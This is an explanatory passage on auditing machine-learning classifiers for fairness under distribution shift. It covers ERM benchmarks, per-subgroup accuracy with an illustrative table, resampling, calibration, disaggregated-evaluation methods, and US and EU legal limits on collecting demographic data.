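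Recent benchmarks confirm the narrow finding. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) found no training objective that significantly beat empirical risk minimization (ERM) when settings were chosen using validation data that resembled the training data, and several objectives did significantly worse in one of its two test conditions. In *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026), ERM scored 0.8 to 3 points higher than a newer method on four image datasets, too few to establish the difference statistically. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) beat plain ERM on most shifts between image styles by also giving the model a description of the style, but the gains tended to shrink as the models grew.

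Other work disputes what the finding means. On many benchmarks, models that do better on data like the training data also do better on new data, a pattern called accuracy on the line. If this always held, ordinary validation would be a safe way to choose a model. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) attributes both this pattern and ERM's success to datasets in which no shortcut changes harmfully. Most of the leading benchmarks it examined have this defect. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that the pattern can hold across a whole test set but fail in coherent subsets of it. On Adult-Confounded, the ranking of ERM, ARL and EIIL reverses completely between training and testing, so ERM's good record elsewhere is no reason to trust it there.

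### Accuracy in every combination of subgroup and label

If ordinary validation accuracy is unsafe, the simplest improvement is to measure accuracy separately for each combination of subgroup and label, often called a cell. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 held-out records with the same correlation between subgroup and label as the Adult-Confounded training set. The invented results below are consistent with the earlier ERM accuracy estimates of 97% on typical people and 27% on the exceptions.

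| | People | Correct predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-earning men | 627 | 608 | 97% |
| Low-earning women | 313 | 304 | 97% |
| Low-earning men | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| High-earning women | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 928 | 93% |

The average accuracy hides the two failing cells because they contain only 60 people. Accuracy by sex hides them too, since the classifier labels 93.0% of men and 92.5% of women correctly. Only splitting the results by both sex and income shows that it misclassifies four out of five high-earning women.

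The Waterbirds results of Creager and colleagues have the same problem. ERM's average test accuracy was 97.3%, but it classified only 60.3% of waterbirds on land correctly. These images make up about 11% of the held-out data, so errors on 40% of them should have kept the average below 96%. The published average must therefore weight each group by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land are only 1.2% of the training images, and at that weight the errors lower the average by only half a point.

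### Resampling the test data

An auditor who knows the accuracy in each cell can estimate accuracy under other correlations without collecting new records. If $a_{s,y}$ is the accuracy for people in subgroup $s$ with label $y$, and $\pi_{s,y}$ is their share of an imagined future population, then

$$\text{accuracy}=\sum_{s,y}\pi_{s,y}\,a_{s,y}$$

Resampling the records in those proportions gives the same result on average. The example classifier's accuracy falls from 93% to 79% if typical people make up 75% of each sex, to 62% if sex and income are unrelated, and to 31% under a full reversal.

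A developer can choose between ERM and EIIL without predicting the future correlation exactly. By the earlier estimates for Adult-Confounded, ERM is more accurate than EIIL only while typical people make up more than 65% of the population, so the developer only has to judge whether their share could fall below that level. Creager and colleagues similarly suggest choosing EIIL's reference classifier using validation data that has the expected kind of shift but not the exact test distribution.

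Resampling reduces precision. With 1,000 records, the standard error is about 0.8 points for the 93% figure but about 5 points for the 31% figure, because the latter depends almost entirely on 60 people. Resampling also can't fill an empty cell.

The calculation also assumes that the people within each cell stay the same, so it would have missed the extra photographs and older patients that Schrouff and colleagues found in the Colombian skin data. An auditor must also already suspect the right trait. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) reversed the link between gender and hair colour in face images, and the model's predictions reversed too, but a test that reversed the link with some other trait might have shown nothing.

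### What calibration adds

Calibration curves for each subgroup show whether a score of 0.7 means the same for men and women in the audit data, which matters to anyone who uses the scores to make decisions. They don't show whether the model relies on sex, because a classifier that uses only sex can be perfectly calibrated for both groups.

Calibration can therefore supplement the accuracy figures for each cell but can't replace them. Two further checks are the attacker test, which looks for group information left in a representation, and Kumar and colleagues' spuriousness score, which looks for a classifier's use of that information.

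### When unequal performance is not a sign of unfairness

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, studied the opposite mistake of treating any difference in performance between groups as a defect in the model. Suppose that, for both sexes, 10% of people who test negative for an illness have it, as do 60% of those who test positive. The most accurate rule based on the test alone is to predict illness only after a positive result, which is right for 90% of people who test negative and 60% of those who test positive. If 20% of men and 80% of women test positive, the rule is right for 84% of men and 66% of women. No other use of the test would be more accurate for either sex, so equalizing accuracy would require worse predictions for men.

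Pfohl and colleagues drew causal graphs for several ways in which groups can differ and worked out how the best possible model would perform. The best model did not guarantee equal average performance across groups in any of these cases. Depending on the graph, an auditor may be able to explain a gap by controlling for another variable.

| How the groups differ | What explains the gap |
|---|---|
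| The features differ, but the same features imply the same risk | The features |
| Base rates differ, but people with the same label have similar features | The label |
| The same features imply different risks for another reason | The score, if the model makes the best forecast for each group |

The first two rows apply to models that don't receive group membership as an input. To control for a variable $V$, Pfohl and colleagues give each person the weight $w=P(A=a\mid V)$, the probability that someone with that value of $V$ belongs to group $a$. They then compare the group's actual performance with the weighted performance of the whole population:

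$$T_a=\mathbb E[m\mid A=a]-\frac{\mathbb E[w\,m]}{\mathbb E[w]}$$

where $m$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for an error. In the medical example, with equal numbers of men and women, the weights are 0.2 for a negative test and 0.8 for a positive one. The weighted accuracy is $(0.5\times0.2\times0.9+0.5\times0.8\times0.6)/0.5=66\%$, the same as for women. $T_a$ is therefore zero, and the test results explain the whole gap.

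They tried the method on Californian census records from 2013 to 2018, with groups defined by race and ethnicity. Differences in the features explained more of the performance gaps in predicting income than in predicting public health insurance. Knowing the group also improved the insurance predictions for nearly every group.

A model that guesses at random in the medical example would also have $T_a=0$, so a zero can't distinguish a fair gap from a badly fitted model. The method also has little power when the features reveal the group, because few people in the other group are then comparable. In Adult, the relationship column alone reveals many people's sex, so controlling for every column could make almost any gap between the sexes look justified.

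The method also assumes that the records represent the population of interest. If someone selected them by both group and label, as in Adult-Confounded, even the best model for each group in those records may not satisfy sufficiency in the full population. The auditor can't tell from the audit data alone how the records were selected, so they have to state an assumption about this. Pfohl and colleagues also assume that predicting the recorded label accurately serves the fairness goal, which is not true if the label records an injustice.

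### Auditing a model trained without group labels

All these checks require people's group membership, even for ARL and EIIL, which train without it. Ghosh and colleagues, who point out this conflict, used simple regressions to look for what ARL was using in place of sex, but found no obvious proxies. Without group labels, a developer may not know which groups the method has helped.

An audit needs fewer labels than training does, but it still needs many when a subgroup is rare. To measure accuracy for high-earning women with a standard error of three percentage points, an auditor needs about 270 of them if the accuracy is around 60%. In a population like Adult's, that means asking about 7,400 random people for their sex. Because the auditor already knows everyone's income label, asking only high earners would reduce this to about 1,800 people.

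Protecting privacy further increases the number of people an audit needs. One method that Ghosh and colleagues compared learns from a deliberately randomised version of each person's group label. An auditor could similarly have people report their true sex with a probability of 75% and the other sex otherwise. With equal numbers of men and women, the gap between the reported groups would be half the true gap, so the auditor would need about four times as many people to estimate the true gap with the same precision.

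### Legal limits on collecting group data

In the United States, the rules depend on the field. For credit, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. But for loans to buy or refinance a main home, lenders must request ethnicity, race, sex, marital status and age so that regulators can monitor compliance. A lender may also ask as part of a voluntary self-test of its compliance, if it tells applicants that they don't have to answer.

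Lenders that can't ask applicants their race or ethnicity can estimate it from surnames and addresses, using a method the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published in 2014. But Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work showing that errors in such estimates can void the guarantees of fair training methods. Even lenders that are allowed to collect the data for an audit may not be allowed to give it to the model, because in some settings that would be illegal discrimination.

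In the European Union, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Sex and age are not on the list, so an audit by sex is legally easier than one by race, though the ordinary rules on personal data still apply. Estimating a listed trait may not avoid the prohibition, because the Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that it also covers data that reveal such a trait indirectly.

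Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes a narrow exception for providers of high-risk AI systems. They may process these special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and record why they needed it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

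Article 10(5) also requires providers to delete the data once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends. A provider that wants to recheck the model after the correlation has shifted may therefore have to collect data on people's group membership again.
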